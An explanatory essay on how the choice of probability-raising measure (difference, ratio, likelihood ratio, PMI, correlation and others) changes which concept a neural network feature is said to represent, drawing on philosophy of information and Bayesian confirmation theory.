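# How the choice of probability-raising measure changes what a signal or neural feature is said to represent

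## What it means for a signal to carry information about something

Philosophers use the term natural information for the link between smoke and fire, or between tracks in the snow and the deer that left them. One event carries information about another, and an animal or a person can learn of the second from the first. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use the same idea when they try to work out what the parts of a trained network represent. Suppose a network that processes photographs has a feature (a quantity it computes from each photograph) that is active mostly on pictures of dogs. The feature might represent dogs, but it might also represent mammals or poodles, since every dog is a mammal and some dogs are poodles. A natural answer is that the feature represents whatever its activity makes more probable, but its activity may well make all three more probable, and which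 probability increases most can depend on how one measures the increase.

### From activations to frequencies

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives from an earlier part of the network by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation on a given picture. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore turns a picture into a list of 1,000 activations, which one can treat as a point in a 1,000-dimensional activation space. Single neurons often respond to a mix of unrelated things, so researchers also look at directions in this space. A direction assigns one weight to each neuron. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a total that measures how far the picture's point lies along the direction. A direction is called a feature direction when people interpret this total as the degree to which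 some concept is present. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Probability-raising relates events that either happen or don't, but activations come in degrees, so we count a feature as active on a picture when its activation is above a chosen threshold. Let *e* be the event that the feature is active, and let *h* be a candidate content, treated as a proposition that is true or false of each picture, such as "the picture shows a dog". Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures and the feature is active on 400 of them.

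| Candidate *h* | Pictures where *h* is true | Active pictures where *h* is true | Base rate | Posterior | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | 3,000 | 396 | 30% | 99% | 13.2% |
| dog | 500 | 320 | 5% | 80% | 64% |
| poodle | 50 | 48 | 0.5% | 12% | 96% |

The *base rate*, P(h), is how often *h* is true in the whole dataset. For dogs, it is 500 pictures out of 10,000. The *posterior*, P(h|e), is how often *h* is true when the feature is active, which for dogs is 320 pictures out of 400. The *likelihood*, P(e|h), is how often the feature is active when *h* is true, which for dogs is 320 out of 500. People easily confuse the posterior with the likelihood, but the two can differ widely. In the poodle row, the feature is active for nearly every picture of a poodle, but only 12% of the pictures that activate it show a poodle.

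All these numbers depend on the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold leaves only 100 active pictures, 99 of them dogs. The posterior for dogs rises from 80% to 99%, while the likelihood falls from 64% to about 20%. A higher threshold can never raise the likelihood, because it only removes pictures from the active set. Its effect on the posterior depends on which pictures produce the strongest activations.

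The probabilities here are frequencies, not degrees of belief. They are shares of a dataset or, for an animal's signal, shares of the occasions in some population. A frequency has to be counted within a set, and the choice of set can change the answer. Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* discusses an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan about ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, a magnet that points north also points towards water with less oxygen, while in the southern hemisphere the oxygen-poor water lies the other way. How often "north" goes with "less oxygen" therefore depends on which bacteria one counts. Partly because of such cases, and partly because one-off events have no frequency, Scarantino prefers to read probabilities as the degree of support that background data gives. For a network, the frequencies can be counted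 from its dataset, but "the base rate of dogs" still means the base rate in a particular collection of pictures.

### Dretske's condition and why it is too strict

The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) restates the book's central definition. A signal carries the information that something is so if and only if the probability of its being so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows (the posterior), but less than 1 given that prior knowledge alone (the base rate). The receiver's prior knowledge narrows the set of cases used to calculate both probabilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if, given the reading, there is no chance of an empty tank. The requirement on the base rate excludes anything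 that was already certain, so no feature carries the information that a picture is a picture.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than a lower cutoff such as 0.9. First, with a cutoff of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that an animal is brown (probability 0.91) and the information that it is large (0.91), but not the information that it is brown and large, since the joint probability may be lower than 0.9. Second, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, just as a copy of a copy preserves the text. Dretske calls this the xerox principle, and it fails with a cutoff below 1 because small errors at each link can add up to a large one over the chain. Third, information is tied to knowledge. If you draw a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't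 know that it is red, so it seems odd to say that you have the information that it is red.

Hardly any real signal meets this standard. The dog feature carries no information about dogs, or even about mammals, because 4 of its 400 active pictures show something else. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, makes the same point with the Geiger counter, which a reviewer of the book had used to illustrate the definition. In real experiments the counter gives some false alarms and misses some particles, but it would be absurd to conclude that the experiment conveyed no information. Dretske had anticipated such worries and proposed holding certain background conditions fixed, so that a doorbell can carry the information that someone is at the door despite the remote chance of faulty wiring. Scarantino replies that this doesn't help with children who press the button and run away, because that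 is an ordinary event.

Suppes also answers Dretske's first two reasons, and the answers seem right. A conjunction can be less probable than its parts, and people are already more suspicious of conclusions that rest on many separate premises. One should also expect information to decay as real signals are copied along a chain. The argument from knowledge is harder to dismiss, and Scarantino concedes that a signal that leaves some doubt can carry information without giving anyone knowledge in the traditional sense.

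The strict definition also poses a problem for theories of representation built on it. As Artiga and Sebastián point out in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, it leaves no room for mistakes. If a brain state can represent a dog only when it makes a dog's presence certain, then no brain state can represent a dog that isn't there. Dretske tried to solve this by treating a creature's learning period differently from what comes after, but Artiga and Sebastián report that most philosophers found his solution unsatisfactory.

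### Changing the probability

Under the requirement that replaced Dretske's, a signal only has to change the probability of what it carries information about. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* compares several versions. In Nicholas Shea's 2007 version, a signal carries information that a condition obtains when the condition is more probable with the signal than without it, for some common natural reason. The version Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2010 does not require such a reason. In a later paper, Scarantino counts any change in probability, so a signal that lowers the probability of something carries negative information about it.

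Some of these authors compare P(h|e) with P(h|not-e), the frequency of *h* when the signal is absent, and others compare it with the base rate P(h). Nothing hangs on this as long as the question is only whether the probability went up. The base rate is a weighted average of the other two:

P(h) = P(e) × P(h|e) + P(not-e) × P(h|not-e)

The prior is a weighted average of the posterior and the probability when the feature is inactive, so a posterior above either of the other two is above both. In the example, dogs make up 80% of the pictures that activate the feature, 1.9% of those that don't (180 of 9,600) and 5% of the whole set. The feature is also active more often on pictures with a dog (64%) than on pictures without one (0.8%).

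Mere coincidence is a different thing, and animals are sensitive to the difference. Stegmann describes Robert Rescorla's experiments with rats that heard a tone and sometimes received a shock. When a shock came with 40% of tones and never without one, the rats learned the association as strongly as they could. At 20% with the tone and none without, they learned it almost as well. But when shocks were just as likely without the tone, at 20% either way, the rats hardly learned anything, although tone and shock coincided as often as before. So a signal can be far from certain and still be worth learning from, provided that it moves the probability. (It isn't always enough. A rat that already predicts the shock from a noise will not pick up a light added alongside the noise, even though the light raises the probability of shock as well.)

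Whether the correlation has to hold for a reason is still in dispute. Scarantino uses an old example of an accidental truth, in which all the coins in a man's pocket happen to be silver. Someone who knows this and learns that a coin is in the pocket also learns that the coin is silver. But accidental correlations are unreliable, since the next coin to go in may be copper. Similarly, if every dog in a picture dataset happens to be on grass, a feature that is active on dogs also carries information about grass, but may lose most of it when somebody adds pictures of dogs on carpets. If the correlation doesn't need a reason, a signal can easily carry information, but that information may not survive a change of dataset.

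### Incremental and overall support

"The signal supports *h*" can mean two things, and Scarantino argues that writers on information have regularly conflated them. The distinction comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 separated the firmness of a hypothesis from an increase in its firmness. *Overall support* is the probability of *h* after the signal, or the posterior. *Incremental support* is how much the signal changed the probability of *h*. Dretske's definition requires maximum overall support and some incremental support.

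A signal can raise the probability of one hypothesis while leaving another more probable overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a test for a rare disease. In a version with made-up numbers, 10 of 10,000 people have the disease, and the test is positive for all 10 of them and for 90 healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 10% and lowers the probability of no disease from 99.9% to 90%. The result is therefore evidence against "no disease", even though "no disease" still has far greater overall support.

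Suppose a signal doubles the probability of a fire, from 1% to 2%. Saying that it carries the information *that* there is a fire suggests something close to proof, so Scarantino recommends the weaker phrase "carries information *about* a fire."

Overall support can't settle by itself what the dog feature stands for, because the broadest candidate always scores at least as high as the narrower ones. Every picture of a dog is a picture of a mammal, so "mammal" can never have a lower posterior than "dog", and "animal" can never have a lower one than "mammal". "Physical object" would beat or tie with nearly every other candidate. Overall support also doesn't measure whether the signal made any difference. If the feature were active on pictures at random, about 30% of its active pictures would still show mammals, because 30% of all the pictures do. To find out what the feature has to do with mammals,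 one has to look at how far the probability moves from the base rate.

### Whether there is information, and which content it gives

Whether a signal raises the probability of *h* settles whether it carries information about *h*, but does little to settle which of several candidates is its content, because almost any signal raises the probability of a great many things. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of activity in the light-sensitive cells of the eye, which makes it more probable that photons are striking the retina, but also that the sun is out, that the person is awake and that the shops are open. Stegmann makes a similar observation about vervet monkeys' alarm call for eagles. The call raises the probability of an eagle, a feathered animal, an object with two eyes and other monkeys running into the bushes, but the researchers who study the calls give only the approaching eagle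 as the content.

Dretske accepted that a signal can have many informational contents at once. For example, a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. This makes informational content less useful for a theory on which a thought is about dogs and not about mammals, or for a researcher who has to give a feature a single label.

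The obvious way to shorten the list of candidates is to ask which one the signal supports most. In some cases the answer is easy. In a hypothetical case from Scarantino, a patient has a 10% chance of measles and a 10% chance of flu. Given a fever, the chance of measles rises to 99% and the chance of flu to 10.01%. Fever carries positive information about both, but it clearly indicates mainly measles.

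The dog feature is harder because its candidates have very different base rates. A relevance measure assigns a number to how much *e* changes the probability of *h*, and that number exceeds a fixed neutral value exactly when the probability rises. *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* (Roche) describes four such measures and notes that no two always rank cases in the same order. By definition, the feature carries information about mammals, dogs and poodles on all four, so the choice of measure can affect only which candidate ranks highest. The feature raises the probability of a dog from 5% to 80% and of a poodle from 0.5% to 12%. Dogs therefore rank above poodles if the measure is the difference between the two probabilities (75 percentage points against 11.5), but below them if it is the ratio (16-fold against 24-fold).

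## The measures, and one feature on which they disagree

The difference and the ratio rank dogs and poodles in opposite orders for the dog feature above. With slightly different counts, four ways of ranking the candidates give four different answers. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pictures and a feature is active on 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 pictures show 90 poodles, 710 other dogs, 100 mammals that aren't dogs, 50 animals that aren't mammals, and 50 scenes with no animal.

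| Candidate *h* | Inputs where *h* is true | Active inputs where *h* is true | Base rate | Likelihood | Posterior | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 20,000 | 950 | 0.20 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 4.75 | 76 |
| mammal | 6,000 | 900 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 15 | 141 |
| dog | 2,000 | 800 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 40 | 196 |
| poodle | 100 | 90 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.089 | 90 | 99 |

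Animal has the highest posterior, mammal the highest D, dog the highest L and poodle the highest R. A researcher who wants one label for the feature can therefore get any of the four from the same counts, depending on the measure.

### Difference, ratio and likelihood ratio

The *difference measure*, D, is the posterior minus the base rate:

D = P(h|e) − P(h)

For mammals, D is 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84. Animals have a higher posterior but also a higher base rate, so their probability rises by only 0.75. D is 0 when the signal doesn't change the probability of *h* and negative when the signal lowers it.

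We can also compute D from the counts. If the feature were active on 1,000 inputs chosen at random, about 60 of them would show mammals, because 6% of all inputs do. The actual number is 900, a surplus of 840. D is that surplus divided by the 1,000 active inputs.

The *ratio measure*, R, divides the posterior by the base rate:

R = P(h|e) / P(h)

For poodles, R is 0.09 / 0.001 = 90. Among 1,000 inputs chosen at random, about 1 would be a poodle, compared with 90 among 1,000 inputs on which this feature is active. The neutral value of R is 1, because the posterior equals the base rate when a signal makes no difference.

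R has a second form, which starts from the likelihood:

P(h|e) / P(h) = P(h and e) / [P(h) × P(e)] = P(e|h) / P(e)

For poodles, the second form gives 0.90 / 0.01, which is again 90. P(e) is the same 1% for every candidate, so ranking a feature's candidates by R gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood. In *Disjunction and Distality*, a paper on probabilistic theories of mental content, Roche and Sober use this identity to show that "the content is whatever has the highest R" and "the content is whatever has the highest likelihood" are the same theory.

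The *likelihood ratio*, L, compares how often the feature is active when *h* is true with how often it is active when *h* is false:

L = P(e|h) / P(e|not-h)

The feature is active on 800 of the 2,000 dogs, or 40%, and on 200 of the 98,000 inputs without a dog, or about 0.204%. The first rate is 196 times the second. As with R, the neutral value is 1.

L is also the factor by which the signal multiplies the odds of *h*, where the odds are the probability of *h* divided by the probability of not-*h*. Before the signal, the odds of a dog are 1 to 49 (2,000 inputs against 98,000). Given the signal, they are 4 to 1 (800 against 200), which is 196 times as high.

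R and L nearly coincide for poodles (90 and 99) but are far apart for animals (4.75 and 76). R compares the likelihood with the feature's overall rate of activity, and animals account for 95% of that activity. L compares the likelihood with the feature's rate of activity on inputs without animals, P(e|not-h). If all 1,000 active inputs showed an animal, that rate would be zero and L for "animal" would be infinite.

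### Ratio or PMI?

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of R. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each additional bit means that R has doubled. The PMI is 2.25 bits for animal, 3.91 for mammal, 5.32 for dog and 6.49 for poodle. PMI always ranks candidates in the same order as R, because a larger number has a larger logarithm.

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, call two measures ordinally equivalent if they always agree on which of two cases has the stronger support. Here, a case pairs one signal with one candidate content, so the measures must agree even when the two cases involve different signals. Applying any strictly increasing function to a measure gives an ordinally equivalent measure.

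Ordinally equivalent measures can still give very different numbers. Crupi and colleagues use a version of the likelihood ratio, (L − 1) / (L + 1), which runs from −1 to 1 and is neutral at 0. On this version, animal scores 0.974, poodle 0.980, mammal 0.986 and dog 0.990. The order is the same as on L, but dog's lead over animal, which looked large at 196 against 76, now looks tiny. So if ordinal equivalence is all we care about, we can say that dog scores highest on the likelihood ratio, but not whether its lead is large or small.

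The logarithm is useful when signals accumulate. Suppose a second feature raises the probability of a dog from 0.80 to 0.96. Ratios multiply, so R is 40 for the first step, 1.2 for the second and 48 for the two together. The PMIs add (5.32 + 0.26 = 5.58). Differences add without a logarithm (0.78 + 0.16 = 0.94). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requiring support to be strictly additive singles out one form in each of the three main families: D itself, the logarithm of R and the logarithm of L.

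R and PMI can also rank candidates differently when averaged over features. Suppose one candidate has an R of 100 for one feature and 1 for another, while a second candidate has an R of 20 for both. The first has the higher average R (50.5 against 20), but the second has the higher average PMI (4.3 bits against 3.3). So although R and PMI always rank the candidates of a single feature in the same order, the choice between them matters for a score that averages over many features.

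### Four more measures

Four other measures matter later. Two of them are differences that use a comparison group other than the whole dataset:

S = P(h|e) − P(h|not-e)

N = P(e|h) − P(e|not-h)

S compares the active inputs with the inactive ones. For dogs, it is 0.80 − 0.012 = 0.788. Rescorla's rats learned to link the tone with the shock when S was well above 0, but hardly at all when it was 0. N uses the same two rates as L but subtracts them instead of dividing. For poodles, it is 0.90 − 0.009 = 0.891.

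People who score classifiers call the posterior *precision* and the likelihood *recall*. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls S "markedness" and N "informedness". Powers also notes that psychologists call S "DeltaP" and have found it a good predictor of the associations people form.

The *correlation coefficient*, phi, is the ordinary Pearson correlation from statistics, with 1 standing for "true" or "active" and 0 for "false" or "inactive":

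phi = [P(h and e) − P(h) × P(e)] / √[P(h) × P(not-h) × P(e) × P(not-e)]

Phi reaches 1 only if the feature is active on exactly the inputs where *h* is true. Philosophers have sometimes used "correlation" more loosely. Roche and Sober quote a passage in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor seems to mean just a high conditional probability by a high degree of correlation, and they show how far this is from the statistical sense. Suppose that *h* is true of 99.9% of all inputs but only 99.0% of those on which the feature is active. The posterior is very high, but phi is negative because the feature's being active makes *h* slightly less probable.

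The fourth measure, Z, is the fraction of the distance to certainty that the signal covers. Z is D divided by the largest possible rise, 1 − P(h), if the probability of *h* goes up, and by the largest possible fall, P(h), if it goes down. The probability of animals started 0.80 short of certainty and the signal raised it by 0.75, so Z is 0.94.

| Candidate *h* | S | N | phi | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
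| animal | 0.758 | 0.047 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| mammal | 0.848 | 0.149 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| dog | 0.788 | 0.398 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| poodle | 0.090 | 0.891 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

S is highest in the mammal row, N in the poodle row, phi in the dog row and Z in the animal row. These four measures disagree about the feature, just as the posterior, D, L and R do. D, S and N are all differences between two probabilities, but N favours a different content from the other two, so readers need to know which difference somebody used.

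### One surplus, divided in different ways

All these measures are closely related. Let the *surplus* be how much more often *e* and *h* occur together than they would if they were independent:

surplus = P(h and e) − P(h) × P(e)

For dogs, this is 0.008 − 0.0002 = 0.0078, or 780 inputs out of 100,000. The surplus is 750 inputs for animals, 840 for mammals and 89 for poodles. Every measure so far except L is the surplus divided by something (for R, one first has to subtract 1, so that the neutral value becomes 0):

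| Measure | What to divide the surplus by |
|---|---|
| D | P(e) |
| S | P(e) × P(not-e) |
| R − 1 | P(e) × P(h) |
| Z, if the probability rises | P(e) × P(not-h) |
| N | P(h) × P(not-h) |
| phi | √[P(e) × P(not-e) × P(h) × P(not-h)] |

To get the entry for S, write the base rate as the weighted average given earlier and subtract it from the posterior:

D = P(h|e) − [P(e) × P(h|e) + P(not-e) × P(h|not-e)] = P(not-e) × [P(h|e) − P(h|not-e)]

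The last bracket is S, so S = D / P(not-e). For this feature P(not-e) is 0.99, so S is D divided by 0.99 for every candidate. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so D and S always rank the candidates for any fixed feature alike.

D and S are still not ordinally equivalent, because they can rank cases differently when the signals differ. In an example from Crupi and colleagues, one signal occurs 1% of the time and raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.15 to 0.48, and another occurs 65% of the time and raises the probability of a second hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.75. D is larger in the first case (0.33 against 0.25), but S is larger in the second (0.71 against 0.33). So although D and S must agree on what this one feature represents, they can disagree about whether it represents dogs better than another feature represents cats.

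The same averaging works for N with the roles of *e* and *h* exchanged. The feature's overall rate of activity is a weighted average of its rates with and without *h*, so P(e|h) − P(e) equals P(not-h) × N. It also equals the surplus divided by P(h), or D × P(e) / P(h). Putting the two together gives:

N = P(e) × D / [P(h) × P(not-h)]

Phi is the geometric mean of S and N, with a minus sign if both are negative. For dogs, it is the square root of 0.788 × 0.398, or about 0.56. Powers explains the relationship through regression. If we code *e* and *h* as 0 or 1, S is the slope of the best straight line for predicting *h* from *e*, N is the slope of the best line for predicting *e* from *h*, and phi is the correlation between *e* and *h*. When the feature is active exactly as often as *h* is true, all three are equal, because P(e) × P(not-e) is then the same as P(h) × P(not-h). This feature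 is active half as often as there are dogs, so S for dogs is about twice N.

For a fixed feature, we can ignore anything that depends only on P(e). What is left of D, phi and N is a single formula with one adjustable exponent, *a*:

D / [P(h) × P(not-h)]ᵃ

With *a* = 0, this is D. With *a* = 1/2, it ranks candidates as phi does, and with *a* = 1, it ranks them as N does.

| Candidate *h* | P(h) × P(not-h) | *a* = 0 (D) | *a* = 1/2 (phi) | *a* = 1 (N) |
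|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| mammal | 0.0564 | 0.84 | 3.5 | 14.9 |
| dog | 0.0196 | 0.78 | 5.6 | 39.8 |
| poodle | 0.000999 | 0.089 | 2.8 | 89.1 |

The product P(h) × P(not-h) is largest, at 0.25, when *h* is true of half the inputs, and shrinks towards 0 as the base rate approaches 0 or 1. Dividing by it gives a bonus to candidates with extreme base rates, and *a* controls the size of the bonus. With *a* = 0, there is no bonus, and mammal comes first. With *a* = 1, the bonus is large enough to put poodle first, even though its D is about a ninth of the others'. In this example, dog comes first for any exponent between about 0.07 and 0.73, so phi isn't close to either boundary. A small bonus is enough to move dog past mammal because their D scores are similar.

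N and R rank the candidates in the same order here, with poodle first, but their orders can differ. R − 1 is proportional to D / P(h), so for a given D, R is higher when the candidate is rare, while N is higher when it is either rare or very common. Suppose half of all inputs are outdoor scenes and all 1,000 active inputs are outdoors, while 10% of all inputs show grass and 22% of the active ones do. R is higher for grass (2.2 against 2), but N is higher for outdoors (0.020 against 0.013).

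L isn't simply the surplus divided by something, but it is a combination of R and Z. The odds of *h* go up both because *h* becomes more probable and because not-*h* becomes less probable. The first change multiplies the odds by R. The second divides them by P(not-h|e) / P(not-h), which is the same as 1 − Z. Therefore, whenever the probability rises:

L = R / (1 − Z)

For dog, R is 40 and Z is 0.796, so L = R / (1 − Z) = 40 / 0.204 ≈ 196. Poodle has a high R but a very low Z, while animal has a high Z but a low R. Dog has fairly high values of both, which gives it the highest L.

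Crupi and colleagues collected eight measures from the literature, including D, S, N, R − 1 and their version of L. They divided every measure except L by the value it would have if the signal made *h* certain. (For lowered probabilities, they divided by the size of the value it would have if the signal ruled *h* out.) All seven became the same measure, Z. For dogs, D is 0.78 out of a possible 0.98, and R − 1 is 39 out of a possible 49. N is 0.398 out of a possible 0.5, since a feature that is active on 1,000 inputs can cover at most half of 2,000 dogs. Each fraction comes to 0.796.

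Crupi and colleagues also give four cases that their eight measures put in eight different orders. The disagreement is somewhat smaller for someone labelling a feature, because the four cases involve four different signals. When one fixed signal raises the probability of every candidate, the eight measures give at most five orders. D, S and the surplus share an order, because they differ only by constant factors when the signal is fixed. R and P(e|h) − P(e) share another, because the second is R − 1 times a constant. The other three orders come from N, L and a measure that coincides with Z when probabilities rise. Phi, which isn't among the eight, adds a sixth order. Most of the other measures that Crupi and colleagues found in the literature are ordinally equivalent to one of the eight.

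### PMI and Shannon's mutual information

The name "pointwise mutual information" invites confusion with the mutual information of Claude Shannon's information theory. Roche and Sober note that some philosophers use "mutual information" for PMI, while information theorists use it for a weighted average of PMI. PMI concerns one signal and one content, such as the feature being active and a dog being present. Shannon's quantity concerns a whole set of possible signals and a whole set of possible contents:

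MI = the sum, over every combination of a signal *e* and a content *h*, of P(h and e) × log[P(h|e) / P(h)]

The possible contents have to exclude one another and cover every input between them. Animal, mammal, dog and poodle don't qualify as one such set, because a poodle is all four. But each candidate forms a set with its own negation, and the feature is always either active or inactive, so we can calculate an average for each candidate from four combinations. For dogs, the calculation is:

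| Combination | Share of inputs | PMI (bits) | Share × PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| active, dog | 0.008 | 5.32 | 0.0426 |
| active, no dog | 0.002 | −2.29 | −0.0046 |
| inactive, dog | 0.012 | −0.72 | −0.0087 |
| inactive, no dog | 0.978 | 0.012 | 0.0113 |

The last column adds up to 0.041 bits for dog. The same calculation gives 0.033 bits for mammal, 0.020 for animal and 0.006 for poodle. Poodle comes last here even though it had the highest PMI. The PMI of an active feature and a poodle is 6.49 bits, but they occur together on only 90 of 100,000 inputs, so this combination adds very little to the average. Both calculations are correct, but a claim that a feature has high "mutual information" with poodles may be true if it refers to that single combination and false if it refers to the average.

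The average also isn't a relevance measure. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when the feature and the candidate are independent, so it doesn't indicate whether activity makes dogs more or less likely. Suppose a second feature is active on exactly the 99,000 inputs where this one is inactive. Its activity lowers the probability of a dog from 2% to 1.2%, so it counts against "dog" on every relevance measure. Its mutual information with dogs is still 0.041 bits, because swapping the labels "active" and "inactive" only reorders the rows of the table. For the same reason, the average is always equal for "dog" and "no dog". A theory of a signal's content that uses the average therefore needs a further step to pick out one member of the set. Roche and Sober use PMI for that step when they try to build such a theory.

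## When the measures must agree, and what each one favours

The same counts gave four different labels for one feature, but many comparisons come out the same on every measure. It is useful to know when D, R, L and Z have to agree, because then nobody needs to choose between them.

### Equal base rates

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 pictures of dogs and 2,000 of cars, and a feature's activity raises the probability of a dog to 80% and of a car to 5%. Dogs and cars have the same base rate, so the higher posterior for dogs means a larger difference (D), a larger ratio (R), a larger increase in the odds (L) and a larger fraction of the distance to certainty (Z). S, N and phi also rank dogs above cars, because each is the surplus divided by something that depends only on P(e) and P(h), which are the same for both.

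D, R, L and Z still agree if the base rates are equal but the features differ. On all four measures, if two hypotheses start out equally probable, the one that ends up more probable has received more support, even if the evidence for each was different. Roche (2014), in *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties*, treats this as part of what it means to measure an increase in probability.

When the question is which feature best indicates dogs, there is only one content and so only one base rate, and D, R, L and Z all rank the features by their posteriors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) includes this ranking in its comparative account of evidence, in which one item of data supports a hypothesis more than another item does exactly when it gives the hypothesis a higher posterior.

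This agreement isn't always welcome. Consider three features in a dataset where 2,000 of 100,000 inputs show dogs:

| Feature | Active inputs | Active inputs with a dog | Posterior | D | R | L | Z | N | phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 40 | 196 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| B | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 47.5 | 931 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| C | 3,000 | 1,800 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 30 | 73.5 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

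Feature B ranks first on D, R, L and Z, although it misses 1,905 of the 2,000 dogs. A feature active on only one picture in the dataset would score higher than B on all four if that picture showed a dog. So switching among these four measures won't fix this problem for someone looking for a network's dog detector. N and phi penalise the missed dogs more heavily, and C ranks first on both.

Festa and Cevolani (2017), in *Unfolding the grammar of Bayesian confirmation*, exclude N from what they call incremental measures because, even with the hypothesis fixed, N can fall while the posterior rises. S can do the same. Suppose half of all inputs are outdoor scenes. One feature is active on 1% of inputs and raises the probability of "outdoors" to 75%, while another is active on 60% of inputs and raises it to 70%. D is higher for the rare feature (0.25 against 0.20), but S is higher for the common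 one (0.50 against 0.25). Roche also leaves N and S out of the incremental measures, but allows that they may suit some other conception of support. N, at least, fits a familiar one, since people usually expect a good detector to catch most instances of what it is meant to detect.

### The Weak Law of Likelihood

When the feature is fixed and the base rates differ, the measures sometimes still have to agree. The *Weak Law of Likelihood* covers cases where one candidate predicts the feature's activity better in two ways:

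If P(e|h1) > P(e|h2) and P(e|not-h1) < P(e|not-h2), then *e* supports h1 more than h2.

Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 non-dog mammals in the main example are cats, and the feature is active on 20 of them. Its activity raises the probability of a cat from 1% to 2%, so it carries some information about cats. But it is active on 40% of dogs and only 2% of cats, and on 0.2% of inputs without a dog compared with 1% of inputs without a cat. Dog therefore ranks above cat under the law.

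In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji quote an example from the philosopher James Joyce. A child's being Christian is better evidence that the parents are Christian than that they are Hindu, because Christian parents are far more likely than Hindu parents to have Christian children, and non-Christian parents are far more likely than non-Hindu parents to have non-Christian children. Roche and Shogenji list thirteen measures from the literature, including D, R, L, N, S and Z, and show that all of them obey the law.

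The law doesn't settle any of the comparisons between the four original candidates:

| Candidate *h* | P(e\|h) | P(e\|not-h) |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.0475 | 0.0006 |
| mammal | 0.15 | 0.0011 |
| dog | 0.40 | 0.0020 |
| poodle | 0.90 | 0.0091 |

Both columns increase from top to bottom. Each narrower candidate has a higher likelihood but leaves more of the feature's activity unexplained, so the measures can disagree.

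When we broaden a candidate *h* by adding another group of inputs, whether measures can disagree about the change depends on how often the feature is active on the added group. If that rate is higher than the rate on *h*, P(e|h) rises and P(e|not-h) falls, so the broader candidate is better on both. If it is lower than the average rate outside *h*, P(e|h) falls and P(e|not-h) rises, so the broader candidate is worse on both. If it is between the two, both probabilities fall, and the verdict depends on the measure. Broadening "poodle" to "dog" is a case of this last kind, because the feature is active on 37.4% of the added dogs, which is between the average of 0.9% outside "poodle" and the rate of 90% on poodles. Broadening "mammal" to "mammal or scene with no animal" adds inputs with a rate of 0.06%, which is below the average of 0.11% for everything that isn't a mammal, so no measure that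 obeys the law ranks the broader label above "mammal".

The law also applies to chains. Suppose a feature responds to dogs only through a furry texture, so that once we know whether the texture is present, learning whether there is a dog doesn't change the probability that the feature is active. Roche and Shogenji prove that in such a chain the feature supports "furry texture" more than "dog" on every measure that satisfies the law. (The proof assumes that each item in the chain raises the probability of the next and that no item guarantees its neighbour.) The measures can still differ on how much support is lost along the way. Z for the whole chain is the product of Z for each step, so two steps of 0.9 give 0.81. R can be about 100,000 for each step and only 1.01 for the whole chain, if the middle item is so rare that even a 100,000-fold increase leaves it very improbable.

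### Must every measure obey the law?

Joyce thought that any account of evidence worth calling Bayesian had to include a version of this law. Festa and Cevolani disagree, and offer a counterexample that starts from a natural idea. Instead of asking how much the evidence raises the probability of *h*, one can ask how much it lowers the improbability. If improbability is 1 divided by probability, the reduction is:

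1 / P(h) − 1 / P(h|e)

This number is positive exactly when *e* raises the probability of *h*, and for any given *h* it increases with the posterior. But it breaks the law. In the example, the reduction is 50 − 1.25 = 48.75 for dogs and 100 − 50 = 50 for cats, so the feature would get the label "cat", although 800 of its 1,000 active inputs show dogs and only 20 show cats.

Festa and Cevolani reply to this kind of objection that intuitions about such principles are often unreliable. They also point out that some philosophers, following Karl Popper, think that if two hypotheses have the same likelihood, the less probable one should gain more support from a success. No measure can combine that preference with the thinking behind the law. There may be a case for the preference in science, where bold hypotheses are valuable because they have more content, but it is much harder to defend for labels.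 A feature that is active on 40% of dogs and 2% of cats is a poor cat detector, however rare cats are.

### How each measure combines R and Z

For a fixed feature, R depends only on P(e|h), since it equals P(e|h) / P(e). When the feature raises the probability of *h*, Z depends only on P(e|not-h), since it equals 1 − P(e|not-h) / P(e). Roche and Shogenji use two closely related ratios to rewrite most of their thirteen measures. With *r* standing for R − 1, the formulas become short:

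| Measure | In terms of *r* and Z |
|---|---|
| N | P(e) × (r + Z) |
| phi | √(r × Z) × √[P(e) / P(not-e)] |
| D | r × Z / (r + Z) |
| L | (1 + r) / (1 − Z) |

All four go up when *r* and Z both go up, so phi, which isn't on the list of thirteen, obeys the law too.

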